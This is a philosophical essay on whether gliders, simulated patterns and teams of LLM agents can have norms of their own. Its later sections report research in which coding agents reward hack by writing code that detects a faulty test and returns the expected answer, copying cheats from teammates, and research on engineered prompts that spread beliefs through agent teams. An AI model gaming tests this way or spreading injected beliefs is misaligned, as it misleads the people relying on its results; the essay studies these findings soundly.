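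In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis supervised by Beer, Gaul (2025) questions whether anything could be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. Gaul argues that limits derived from a system's whole organisation already reflect everything the system can do. A bacterium that turns away from danger has not changed its position relative to those limits, because it was "in an adaptive trajectory from the start". Gaul prefers to base judgements of good and bad on behaviour. On this view, a shortage of nutrients is bad for *E. coli* because the bacterium avoids it.

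The argument from determinism is less damaging than it looks. In a deterministic world, a driver who brakes before a cliff was always going to brake, but the braking still explains why the car stopped. Adaptivity requires only that part of the system respond to danger in a way that reduces it. The glider does poorly on either account, since it neither regulates its situation nor avoids anything. It lost its organisation, but it is hard to find a sense in which it was doing worse just before that.

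Other patterns in software come closer. In a growing neural cellular automaton, every cell runs a copy of the same small neural network, and together the cells grow a shape and repair it after damage. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* reports that even at rest these shapes keep making small updates and returning to the same pattern of activity, and that suppressing the updates makes them worse at recovering from damage. The study describes this as precarious self-maintenance. The pattern does maintain itself, but researchers normally train the network to produce a shape they have chosen, so they set the standard for a good repair.

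A glider does not regulate itself, but a more elaborate pattern might. Critics who deny that anything in software can be precarious therefore need arguments that apply to any pattern in any program.

### The simulated storm

The best-known argument of this kind is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle observed that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulated mind to understand anything. By the same reasoning, a simulated cell does not starve when it runs out of food, because only a number in the computer has gone down.

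This seems right about Barandiaran and Egbert's model metabolism, which represents chemicals that are not in the machine. The glider is different because it doesn't represent anything. A glider in a computer is as much a glider as one laid out with counters on a board. An engineer could find the electrical states that make up its live and dead cells and check that each depends on the earlier ones as the rules require. The glider is a real pattern, so the remaining issue is whether it is really precarious.

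David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2011), offers a way to decide such cases. Some properties depend only on how a thing's parts affect one another, and a good enough simulation has those properties too. Others depend on what the thing is made of. Wetness is of this second kind, which is why the simulated storm is dry. Chess played by a computer is still chess because being a game of chess is a property of the first kind.

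By this criterion, the storm argument succeeds against only thermodynamic fragility. A program can have systemic and processual fragility, because whether a whole can fall apart and whether its processes depend on one another are both matters of how its parts affect each other. Thermodynamic fragility involves a physical flow of energy or matter, and a program that models such a flow need not depend on it. The pattern in the program would then have only simulated thermodynamic fragility.

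*Life as Plasmas* (2026) follows the philosopher Mark Bickhard and Di Paolo in holding that norms emerge from thermodynamic precariousness. It also uses Bickhard's distinction between simple self-maintenance and a "recursive" form, in which a system switches between processes as conditions change, as a tumbling bacterium does. This switching is a matter of organisation rather than energy flow, so a program could really do it without being thermodynamically precarious. Someone who thinks such a program has no norms has to explain why energy is essential to them.

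### Hardware that runs the same either way

One explanation is that nothing physical depends on what happens to the pattern. When the glider turns into a beehive, the processor keeps applying the same rules to the same cells at the same speed. When a bacterium dies, by contrast, it stops replacing its enzymes and its membrane leaks. A critic can conclude that the glider's end is a loss only to a person watching the screen.

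But a dead bacterium's atoms also carry on as before, so the survival of the most basic level does not show that nothing was lost. Losing a glider also makes a physical difference at its own level, because the memory then holds different charges. A program could use that difference to switch on a lamp when a glider reaches the edge of the grid, and the lamp would stay off if a beehive had formed instead.

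A defender of the metabolic view also cannot dismiss a program just because it mechanically follows rules. *Strange (mental) machines*, by Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, shows why with a dilemma it uses to question enactivism. Some enactivists think that organisms evaluate their own condition. Suppose a bacterium does so through changes in its structure. If those changes need a further evaluation to give them meaning, the explanation never ends. If mechanism alone is enough, it is unclear what the bacterium has that a machine must lack.

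The surviving part of the argument is about how much each system is given without having to maintain it. A glider is given cells that never wear out, rules that always apply and a clock that starts each step. It maintains only an arrangement of live and dead cells. On the metabolic view, this is too little to give it norms of its own. On the habit view, it may be enough, since a habit also maintains a pattern in tissue that something else keeps alive. The behaviour of the hardware doesn't favour either view.

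### Pausing, copying and restoring

An operator can pause the game for a year, run saved copies of it on ten other computers, or restore the glider after it has become a beehive, but no one can do any of this to a mouse. The three operations raise different difficulties, and pausing raises the least serious one.

Some organisms also pause, more or less. The dried tardigrade and the dormant organisms that McShaffrey and colleagues mention can revive after having almost no metabolism. But dormancy cannot go on indefinitely, and in yeast it may turn into death when the cells lose the ability to express their genes. A file left on a disk for a year, by contrast, normally does not change.

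It is doubtful, though, that the file contains a glider. A glider is a pattern that reappears in a new place after four steps, and a single frozen frame does not do that. The file is more like a set of instructions for continuing the glider. Within the game, a pause is not an event, because step 3 follows step 2 however long the operator is away. Pausing shows that a record of the glider can outlast its activity, but not that the glider itself can.

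Whether something that has copies can be at risk depends largely on what counts as the same individual. If ten computers run the same game and someone erases the glider on one of them, nine gliders of that type remain, but one glider is gone. Similarly, when a bacterium divides into two almost identical daughters, the survival of one does not undo the death of the other.

Beer counts a glider at one step as the same individual as a glider at the next only if the later one lies entirely within the region that the earlier one could have influenced. A copy on another computer is therefore a different glider. The criterion can be surprisingly strict. Enthusiasts have devised ways to turn a glider round by steering it into other patterns, but in every case that *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* examines, the collision destroys the glider and a new one emerges a few steps later.

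The objection that a program can be restored is harder to answer, because a loss that anyone can easily reverse hardly seems to be a loss. Researchers who train software agents in simulated worlds rely on such reversals constantly. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out that the "terminal states" in these worlds are often arbitrary, and that reaching one just moves the simulation on to its next episode. An agent can fall into a pit thousands of times during training without dying in any sense that should matter to it.

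The best reply is that a system that could be restored can still be at risk. Even if a laboratory could rebuild dead bacteria atom by atom, any that nobody rebuilt would stay dead, and starvation would still be bad for them. Similarly, a program with no backup is gone once someone erases it. The operator decides whether to keep a backup, and having one affects how much is lost in a failure but not whether it was a failure.

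This reply works only if the thing that failed already had a standard of its own. The swimmer had one, but whether the program does is disputed. So neither the possibility of restoring a program nor this reply settles whether the program has norms. The possibility of restoring it does count against any view that derives a program's norms entirely from the threat of irreversible loss, because most programs face no such threat.

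Some engineers include the continued existence of one individual in their definition of precariousness. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) calls an artificial system precarious if it regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity. These conditions must be able to fail and must depend partly on what the system does, and changes in them must affect its later behaviour. The resulting norm concerns what "the same individual can continue to be and do". By this definition, "homeostatic" agents, which keep certain internal quantities within bounds, are precarious, but personal assistants that remember their users between conversations are not.

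The glider fails the requirement to regulate, so the definition is stricter than Beer's work in this respect. It is looser in another, because it does not require the limits to come from the system's organisation. A designer could choose the quantities that a homeostatic agent has to keep steady. Such an agent might behave very much like an animal looking after itself and still have only derived norms.

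### Memory that has to be refreshed

A cell membrane disintegrates when the metabolism that maintains it stops, but the bits a program has written stay in memory when the program has nothing left to do. The pattern in the program therefore seems clearly to fail Di Paolo and Thompson's test, because its components remain when its activity ends and the outside support continues.

The main memory of most computers stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit has to read and rewrite every bit, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. Without power, the contents soon disappear. The charges that make up a glider in the Game of Life are therefore physically far from equilibrium, so software does have some thermodynamics.

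A glider in the Game of Life does nothing to maintain the charges that store it in memory. The circuit refreshes a glider, a beehive and random noise in the same way, and would do so even if every cell in the grid were dead. The glider depends on the power supply as a plant depends on the sun. Needing power makes a program vulnerable, but a pattern would be thermodynamically precarious in its own right only if its activity helped keep the power on.

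A better reply distinguishes the bits in memory from the pattern they form. Even when the computer is on and its memory is working perfectly, a live cell with no live neighbours dies at the next step. A glider persists only if cells keep coming to life in the right places, and those births depend on the rest of the glider. If the cell at (0,1) is removed, the birth at (1,0) does not happen and the bits in memory no longer form a glider, although the grid, the rules and the electricity are all still there.

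Patterns can disappear while the computer running them keeps working normally. Beer randomly filled grids of 100 by 100 cells and counted the gliders over time. Interactions with their surroundings destroyed almost all the gliders that were present by chance at the start. New ones formed, and for a wide range of starting densities the number of gliders peaked after about 60 steps and then fell over several thousand more, usually to zero.

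Di Paolo and Thompson could object that cells die because Conway wrote their death into the rules, and that changing one line would let live cells stay alive for ever. This is true of single cells, but the glider's dependence on its network of processes follows from the rules without being written as a line in the program. Beer and colleagues needed a good deal of work to uncover it. Deliberate design also does not settle whose need it is, as with the bacterium whose gene biologists disabled.

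The objection is right that a glider does no work to hold off its decay. A cell has to do work to repair its membrane, whereas the computer does all the work of renewing the glider. So the glider meets the test as worded but lacks a feature of every organism the test was meant to describe.

### Programs that cannot outlive their machines

Copying and restoring are possible because engineers build computers to keep software separate from hardware. Geoffrey Hinton, in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), suggested giving up this separation. In an ordinary neural network, the knowledge consists of numerical weights that work on any suitable machine, so it is in effect immortal. But making machines behave this uniformly takes a lot of energy. Hinton proposed instead using cheap, low-power analog hardware whose parts differ slightly, and letting each device learn to use its own peculiarities.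 In this "mortal computation", as he called it, the learned weights would be useless in any other device and would be lost when the hardware failed.

Hinton mainly wanted to save energy and had no theory of norms in mind. Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston brought the idea closer to biology in *Mortal Computation* (2023). They connect it with cybernetics and Friston's free energy principle, and treat a mortal computer as something that has to preserve the boundary between itself and its surroundings to keep computing.

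Mortal computation defeats at least the simple form of the argument from copying and restoring, because no one could reload the program on a new device, though another device might learn to imitate it. It also weakens the argument from hardware, because what the program does now depends on the particular device that runs it. But a mortal program is not necessarily precarious, since it may not have to do anything to stay in existence. A fresco, likewise, is lost if its wall falls but does nothing to keep the wall standing. If one of Hinton's devices could lie in a drawer for a year without losing its weights, it would be like Jonas's idle machine, except that its program would be unique.

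The version that Ororbia and Friston describe is a better candidate, since its activity is supposed to help preserve the system that carries it out. If that activity came to include rebuilding the hardware, Jonas would have no reason to object, but the example would no longer tell us much about software, because the system would be an artificial body that computes.

On the habit view, a program may not need to be mortal to have something at risk. A cellist's skill is mortal in Hinton's sense because it fits one nervous system and one pair of hands, and she can pass it on only by teaching. But the skill is precarious because it fades without practice, even if her hands stay healthy.

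## Whether groups of AI agents could have norms of their own

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Practice does not normally change the model, because its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools and files and running it in a loop until it finishes a task. If such agents have anything like a habit, it is probably in what they write down and how they respond to one another.

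### What has changed for single agents

Barandiaran and Almendros tested language models against the three conditions for agency from 2009. They concluded that the models fail the first two, individuality and normativity, and partly fail the third, interactional asymmetry.

On their account, the system lacks individuality because people build it and keep it running. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text that the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes, but none of these produces itself.

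Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model fails the normativity condition because nothing about it would degrade without its own activity, and because engineers chose the error it learned to reduce. It can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but otherwise it continues without detecting them. A bare model also fails the asymmetry condition, because it only reacts to prompts and keeps no memory of them. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They accept that a model working from its own earlier output can partly overcome these limits, especially if it has memory and tools.

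Many agents now have such notes. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a team a memory file and warned it before a session ended that it was about to lose everything else in its context. An agent that later reads its file depends partly on a state it produced itself. In *From Text to Life*, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) observed that language models are inactive until something calls them. That is still true of the model, but a simple program can call an agent every few minutes, and the agent can leave instructions for its next call.

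The point about unnoticed mistakes is also out of date. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests required a wrong answer. Vaid instructed them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, but did not mention a faulty test. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it could also see that a teammate had cheated to get around the test.

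| Reason for denying agency | Does it hold for agents with memory and long tasks? |
|---|---|
| People build and maintain the system | Yes |
| It is unclear what the individual is | Yes. A memory file is a new candidate, but several agents can share one |
| Nothing would run down without the system's own activity | Yes for the model, but perhaps not for its notes |
| People set its goals | Mostly. Agents choose many subgoals, in the service of a task someone gave them |
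| It does not notice mistakes unless someone asks | Not in general |
| It has no lasting state and only reacts | Not for the agent as a whole |

Some reasons to doubt that groups of AI agents could have norms of their own were about what agents can do, and those have weakened. The remaining reasons are about whether an agent has anything of its own to maintain, which greater ability does not give it.

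### Standards that engineers build in

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria come from the system itself, two questions that discussions of machine autonomy often conflate. A network that learns from labelled pictures neither evaluates its own behaviour nor supplies the criteria. A controller that steers towards a target measures how far off it is at each moment, but someone else chose the target. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, goes further because it can evaluate a whole course of action by its delayed results, but the rewards still come from outside.

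Rafiee and Sutton think language models can't evaluate their output without an external signal. Vaid's results are evidence against this, because the external signal in those experiments was the faulty test, and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected it. But the model was judging its code against a problem someone had set, so its success is evidence only about whether a system can evaluate itself.

Engineers could try to supply the missing criteria by giving agents something like hunger. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, sets out how to do this. (Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state.) The agent tracks variables such as its energy or its uncertainty, each with a preferred range, and loses reward when they leave that range:

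reward = task reward − λ × cost of leaving the preferred ranges

Suppose a robot's preferred battery charge is between 0.3 and 0.8, and the penalty for being outside that range is the distance outside it multiplied by λ, which is 10. At a charge of 0.2, the robot loses one point, so a task worth half a point leaves it with a net score of −0.5. If the engineer lowers the bottom of the range to 0.1, the robot loses nothing at the same charge, and the task is worth doing. Like the thermostat's owner, the engineer has changed the standard without changing what the robot needs to run.

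The engineer also decides how the robot responds when its internal state worsens. In Candia-Rivera's scheme, its choices can become more cautious or more exploratory, and both responses have models in biology. Candia-Rivera does not claim that the scheme gives a machine a stake in the outcome, and states that artificial systems have no "existential concern".

Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. Competence is the most promising option for the habit view, because an agent could lose it without crossing any threshold set by an engineer. For agents whose weights don't change, much of the competence that could be lost is in shared files and working practices, which may belong to a team.

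### An interaction that continues against its participants' wishes

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, argue that an interaction can sustain itself apart from its participants' aims. Their example is two people who meet while walking in opposite directions along a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step back, and they still block each other. Each matching sidestep keeps them face to face, which makes another one likely in so little space. Their attempts to get past each other prolong the encounter until one of them does something different, such as inviting the other to go first.

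De Jaegher and Di Paolo regard such an interaction as briefly autonomous, in the enactivist sense of closed and precarious. They say the sidesteps serve the interaction but not the walkers' intentions. A sidestep would then be good by the interaction's standard and bad by the walkers', as one would expect if a group could have norms that its members do not share.

The example shows that the pattern doesn't depend on anyone wanting it. But when one walker hesitates, nothing in the encounter works to keep it going. Like a candle flame, the encounter lacks adaptivity, so its ending probably isn't bad for anything.

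De Jaegher and Di Paolo also require the participants in a social interaction to be autonomous and to remain so. If one dancer goes limp and the other carries her around the floor, for example, they are no longer dancing together. On this definition, a group of language models can't have a social interaction unless each model is already autonomous, and Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are. Tomczyk's examples of groups as agents don't support the case for groups of models, because the groups in those examples have living members.

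Under this requirement, the exchange can't be called social, but there could still be a self-sustaining pattern. A group of AI agents might sustain its own organisation even if none of its members sustains itself, just as a cell is alive although none of its molecules is.

*Towards modelling social habits* (Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example, using simulated robots evolved to approach a light. The robots' internal stability depended on how well they did this. When the researchers made them blind to the light, their joint behaviour continued as long as they could sense one another. Bedia and colleagues call this lasting pattern a social habit. In robots whose internal stability did not depend on their performance, the joint behaviour broke down. The researchers chose the original task, but in the first group the robots' effects on one another came to sustain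 the behaviour without it.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Large language models (LLMs) can also settle on a shared practice that nobody chose. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, the program picked two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its last five encounters and its score over them. The prompt did not indicate that the agent belonged to a group.

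Agents rarely matched at first, but then they all came to use the same letter. This happened by round 15 with three of the four models that the researchers tested. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even in groups whose members showed no preference at the start. A simpler version with two letters, Q and M, shows how this happened. On its first move, an agent running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After a match it almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. On the third move, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M returned to M 85 per cent of the time, but with the letters swapped, an agent returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. About 56 per cent of all third moves were M, and M's lead grew in later encounters.

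Flint Ashery and colleagues then introduced agents that always played the other letter. Enough of them could overturn a settled convention, but the share needed depended on the model and the letter. It was 2 per cent of the group in one case and 67 per cent in another. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that all began with the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any such agents in the group.

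Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the groups had created anything. They pointed out that the simulation code narrows an agent's options to the last letter that matched, so repeating a success is trivial. They also suspected that the models' training data described such games and that the models were reproducing the known result. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game in which a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

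In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues noted that the models treated the game as one with a single partner. If agents followed the advice for two players and kept their letter once it matched a partner's, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would not agree. A memorised script also could not explain why a small minority can overturn a convention, or why a group gives one up unprompted.

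The reply is convincing about which letter wins. Training presumably still produced the agents' tendency to repeat a success and the odd asymmetry between Q and M, but it can supply such dispositions, as genes do for a cellist, while the group's history determines the outcome.

The convention also sustains itself. When agents use M, they fill one another's memories with successful uses of M, which leads them to use it again. Each memory holds only five encounters, so if everyone else stopped using M, it would soon drop out of an agent's memory. This dependence on continued use makes the convention precarious in much the same way as the habits of Egbert and Barandiaran's robots.

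It also has the weaknesses of those habits. If the group switches from M to Q, it coordinates as well as before and has lost nothing. The agents don't act to protect M when it is in danger, and no other practice depends on it. Playing Q in a group that uses M is certainly a mistake, because the agent loses 50 points. The group determines which letter is the mistake, but mismatches are bad because the experimenters penalize them.

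### Cheating that spreads

A convention about letters harms nobody, but Vaid studied reward hacking, which the agents' instructions forbade. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, in this case the faulty test. An agent could be honest and either submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

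Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used a model called gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, which worked for three rounds and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round, when there was no earlier code to read, 33 per cent cheated. In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents cheated if they could see a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent if they could see only honest work.

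The cheating in the first round came largely from telling the team, in one sentence of its instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

Vaid thinks the label acts as permission, and the agents' written reasoning often cites it. Changing the label while leaving the cheat in view supports this:

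| What agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, rejecting it in nearly every case | 34% |

The reviewer's figure comes from a separate experiment, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. It still suggests that permission doesn't fully explain the cheating, since a third of the agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had almost always failed. Vaid offers another explanation, which is that the record of a teammate's cheat also shows agents how to pass the faulty test.

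Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from a single agent in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, when the 64 honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats among the remaining agents rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the 64 honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

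This is strong evidence that agents influence one another. Vaid says the automated check provided a "group norm", in the social psychologist's sense of what members of a group do and accept. That sense is useful, but a practice can be common and accepted without anything being good or bad for the group itself.

The cheating also may not have sustained itself. In the networks, the planted agent renewed it every round. In several other experiments, the record held a cheat that Vaid had saved from an earlier team, and agents copied it as readily as they copied live teammates. By contrast, De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe babies who interacted happily with their mothers over a video link but became upset when the researchers substituted a recording of the mother from a few minutes before. Unlike the babies' interaction, which depended on each side responding to the other, the agents' cheating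 apparently required only an example.

Cheating also did not carry over reliably to new problems and new agents. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If cheating had become an established practice, it should have depended less on the problem and on what the agents could still see.

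### Spreading is different from lasting

Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea a mind virus if agents that adopt it behave in ways that pass it on. They used another model to write and improve prompts intended to spread a belief. They then gave one of these prompts to one agent in a team of six and let the team work on a coding project for 30 turns. Some beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread through the team and into the agents' memory files, while harmful ones spread less well. A short warning in the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune.

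An idea that copies itself among AI agents can become common without being precarious, that is, without depending on continued activity to exist. Once an agent has written the idea into a file, it stays there whether or not anyone repeats it. Copying and self-maintenance often go together in organisms, which may be why they are easy to confuse. But they can occur separately, since a mule has to eat to survive even though it cannot reproduce, and a computer virus reproduces without having to maintain itself.

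One of the runs looks more like a network of activities. The agents discussed whales, set up a conservation project, gave one another tasks for it and recorded it in their memories. These activities might have come to support one another, but testing that would have required removing one of them, or the agent that started them, and seeing whether the rest continued. The belief's spread did depend heavily on that agent. In teams where it could reach only one other agent directly, the belief seldom spread any further.

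### Notes that expire

Neither the naming game nor the cheating experiments involves a network of practices that depend on one another. An imaginary team of coding agents shows how one could look in software. The agents share a folder of notes on how to do things, and a clean-up program deletes any note that goes unused for ten tasks in a row.

If each task independently uses a particular note with probability 0.2, the chance that the note goes unused through the next ten tasks is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. At a probability of 0.3, the chance is about 3 per cent. A note that an agent has just used will last about 42 tasks on average at 0.2, and about 115 at 0.3. Real tasks come in batches, so a real note would probably be less safe than these figures suggest.

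Each use keeps the note in the folder, which makes the next use possible, but this is a very minimal loop. The clean-up rule is like a video-game character's health counter. Extending the limit from ten tasks to twenty would cut the 11 per cent risk to about 1 per cent. Nothing changes when a note has gone unused for nine tasks and is about to disappear.

Now let the notes prompt one another. One explains how to write tests and another how to report bugs. A task calls directly for each of them with probability 0.2, independently of the other. When a task calls for one note, the agent follows a link to the other five times out of eight. The chance that a task uses a given note is then

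1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.625) = 0.3

As long as both notes exist, each has a 3 per cent chance of going unused through the next ten tasks. If someone deletes the note on bugs, the chance for the note on tests rises back to 11 per cent. Each supports the other, though either could last for a while alone. A third note, on describing changes to the code, might depend on the others completely. If agents reach it only through links, it will disappear ten tasks after the links do. If it also leads agents from one of the first two notes to the other, every note in the group supports another and is supported by another, as Di Paolo and Thompson's test for closure requires.

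The programmer wrote the rule that deletes notes but did not write this web of dependence, and no event in the code corresponds to the web's collapse. This is an important difference from the health counter. But the web still lacks regulation. If the team switches to a new programming language and the advice on tests becomes useless, agents will stop opening that note, and the rule will become more likely to delete the others too.

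In a more elaborate version, the agents deal with such threats. When a note falls out of use, an agent checks which other notes rely on it, then rewrites it for the new language or moves its links elsewhere. The agents must not simply reopen every old note to reset its count, because that would preserve nonsense along with good advice, just as a memory circuit refreshes every bit regardless of what it stores.

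Finally, the operator adds a nightly backup that automatically restores every note deleted during the day. If the team does 40 tasks a day, even a note that nobody ever uses will be there for the first ten tasks every morning. The notes no longer depend on the agents' activity, so the web isn't precarious. A backup that restores notes only when somebody chooses to use it would not have this effect.

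| Version | Metabolic view | Habit view as its authors state it | Looser reading that drops the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate notes | No norm | No norm | No norm, because each note supports only itself |
| Notes that prompt one another | No norm | No norm, though the organisation has a similar form | Not yet, because nothing regulates the web |
| Linked notes that agents repair | No norm | No norm, unless reading and writing files count as sensing and moving | Plausibly a norm |
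| Repaired notes with automatic restoration | No norm | No norm | Probably none, because the notes persist anyway |

On the metabolic view, none of these groups has norms of its own. However intricate their interactions become, the agents do nothing to rebuild the machines that run them, and if every note vanished, the machines and the model would be unchanged.

The habit view is harder to apply, because these agents have no bodies to move. Barandiaran and Almendros describe an agent's tools as defining its "bodies", but they put the word in quotation marks. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools could count as embodied. An agent that edits a file and then reads the result changes what it senses by acting, which is the basic form of a sensorimotor loop. But Di Paolo and colleagues had in mind continuous bodily skills such as playing the cello, and would have to extend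 their account to include agents' notes.

The looser reading still requires closure, precariousness and regulation, but it doesn't require the activity to be bodily. None of the people who developed the habit view has adopted this reading as a theory, although Egbert and Barandiaran come close when they say that a simulated robot's habits have problems of their own. Someone who accepts it can say that an outdated note is bad for the web and that rewriting it is a success.

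Even then, the norm might come from an operator. The agents presumably repair the notes because an operator wants the coding done and useful notes help. If so, an outdated note is bad by the operator's standard, and the web of notes is just a well-kept set of tools.

### How to recognise a group norm

Suppose a real team of agents has a settled practice, such as having a second agent review every change to the code. It might be a norm that the team's own organisation sustains, or it might have a simpler explanation. The explanations predict different results if researchers interfere:

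| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The agents are following an instruction | The practice soon stops when they remove the instruction |
| It is an effect of training | Agents of the same model do it when working alone, and new teams do it whatever their history |
| The agents are copying an example | A recording works as well as a live team, and the practice fades once examples are out of view |
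| The team's organisation sustains it | It outlasts the instruction and the original members, other practices suffer without it, and the team acts to restore it |

Vaid's experiments include some of these checks. Removing the sentence about acceptance nearly eliminated the cheating in teams with an empty record, so an instruction explains most of that cheating. Training alone can't explain why the same model rarely cheated when working by itself but nearly always did after seeing an accepted cheat. But training probably affects which models are susceptible, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

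An instruction can also start a practice that later sustains itself, as the company's app did with phone-checking. To test for this, researchers need to remove the instruction after the practice has taken hold, similarly to how Bedia and colleagues blinded their robots to the light. Uniform behaviour across teams does not prove that training is the whole explanation, because bacteria of the same species also tend to seek the same food.

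Researchers could test whether a practice belongs to the team by replacing the agents one at a time. If the practice survives after all the original members are gone, the researchers can clear the shared files to see whether the agents sustain it through their interactions or whether newcomers only follow a document, which would be an instruction even if an agent wrote it.

Agents correcting each other is more useful evidence of a norm than most of them behaving the same way. If the review step is the team's own norm, agents should notice and respond when one of them skips it, and their efforts should increase as skipping becomes common. In Vaid's networks, the warnings that look like correction came from agents planted to post them, and they defended a rule that Vaid had written into every agent's instructions.

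The best test would be a case where the practice conflicts with the task, such as when reviews have stopped catching errors and only slow the team down. A team that keeps reviews for the operator's sake should drop them once it has evidence of this. If it keeps them, rearranges other work to protect them and revives them after the operator removes them, the operator's standard no longer explains its behavior. Researchers would still have to rule out a persistent tendency from training by checking that the same agents drop useless reviews when they work outside the team. They would also have to show that the team's other practices depend on reviews. Otherwise, reviews may be a single habit that has taken hold in the team, as smoking can in a person.
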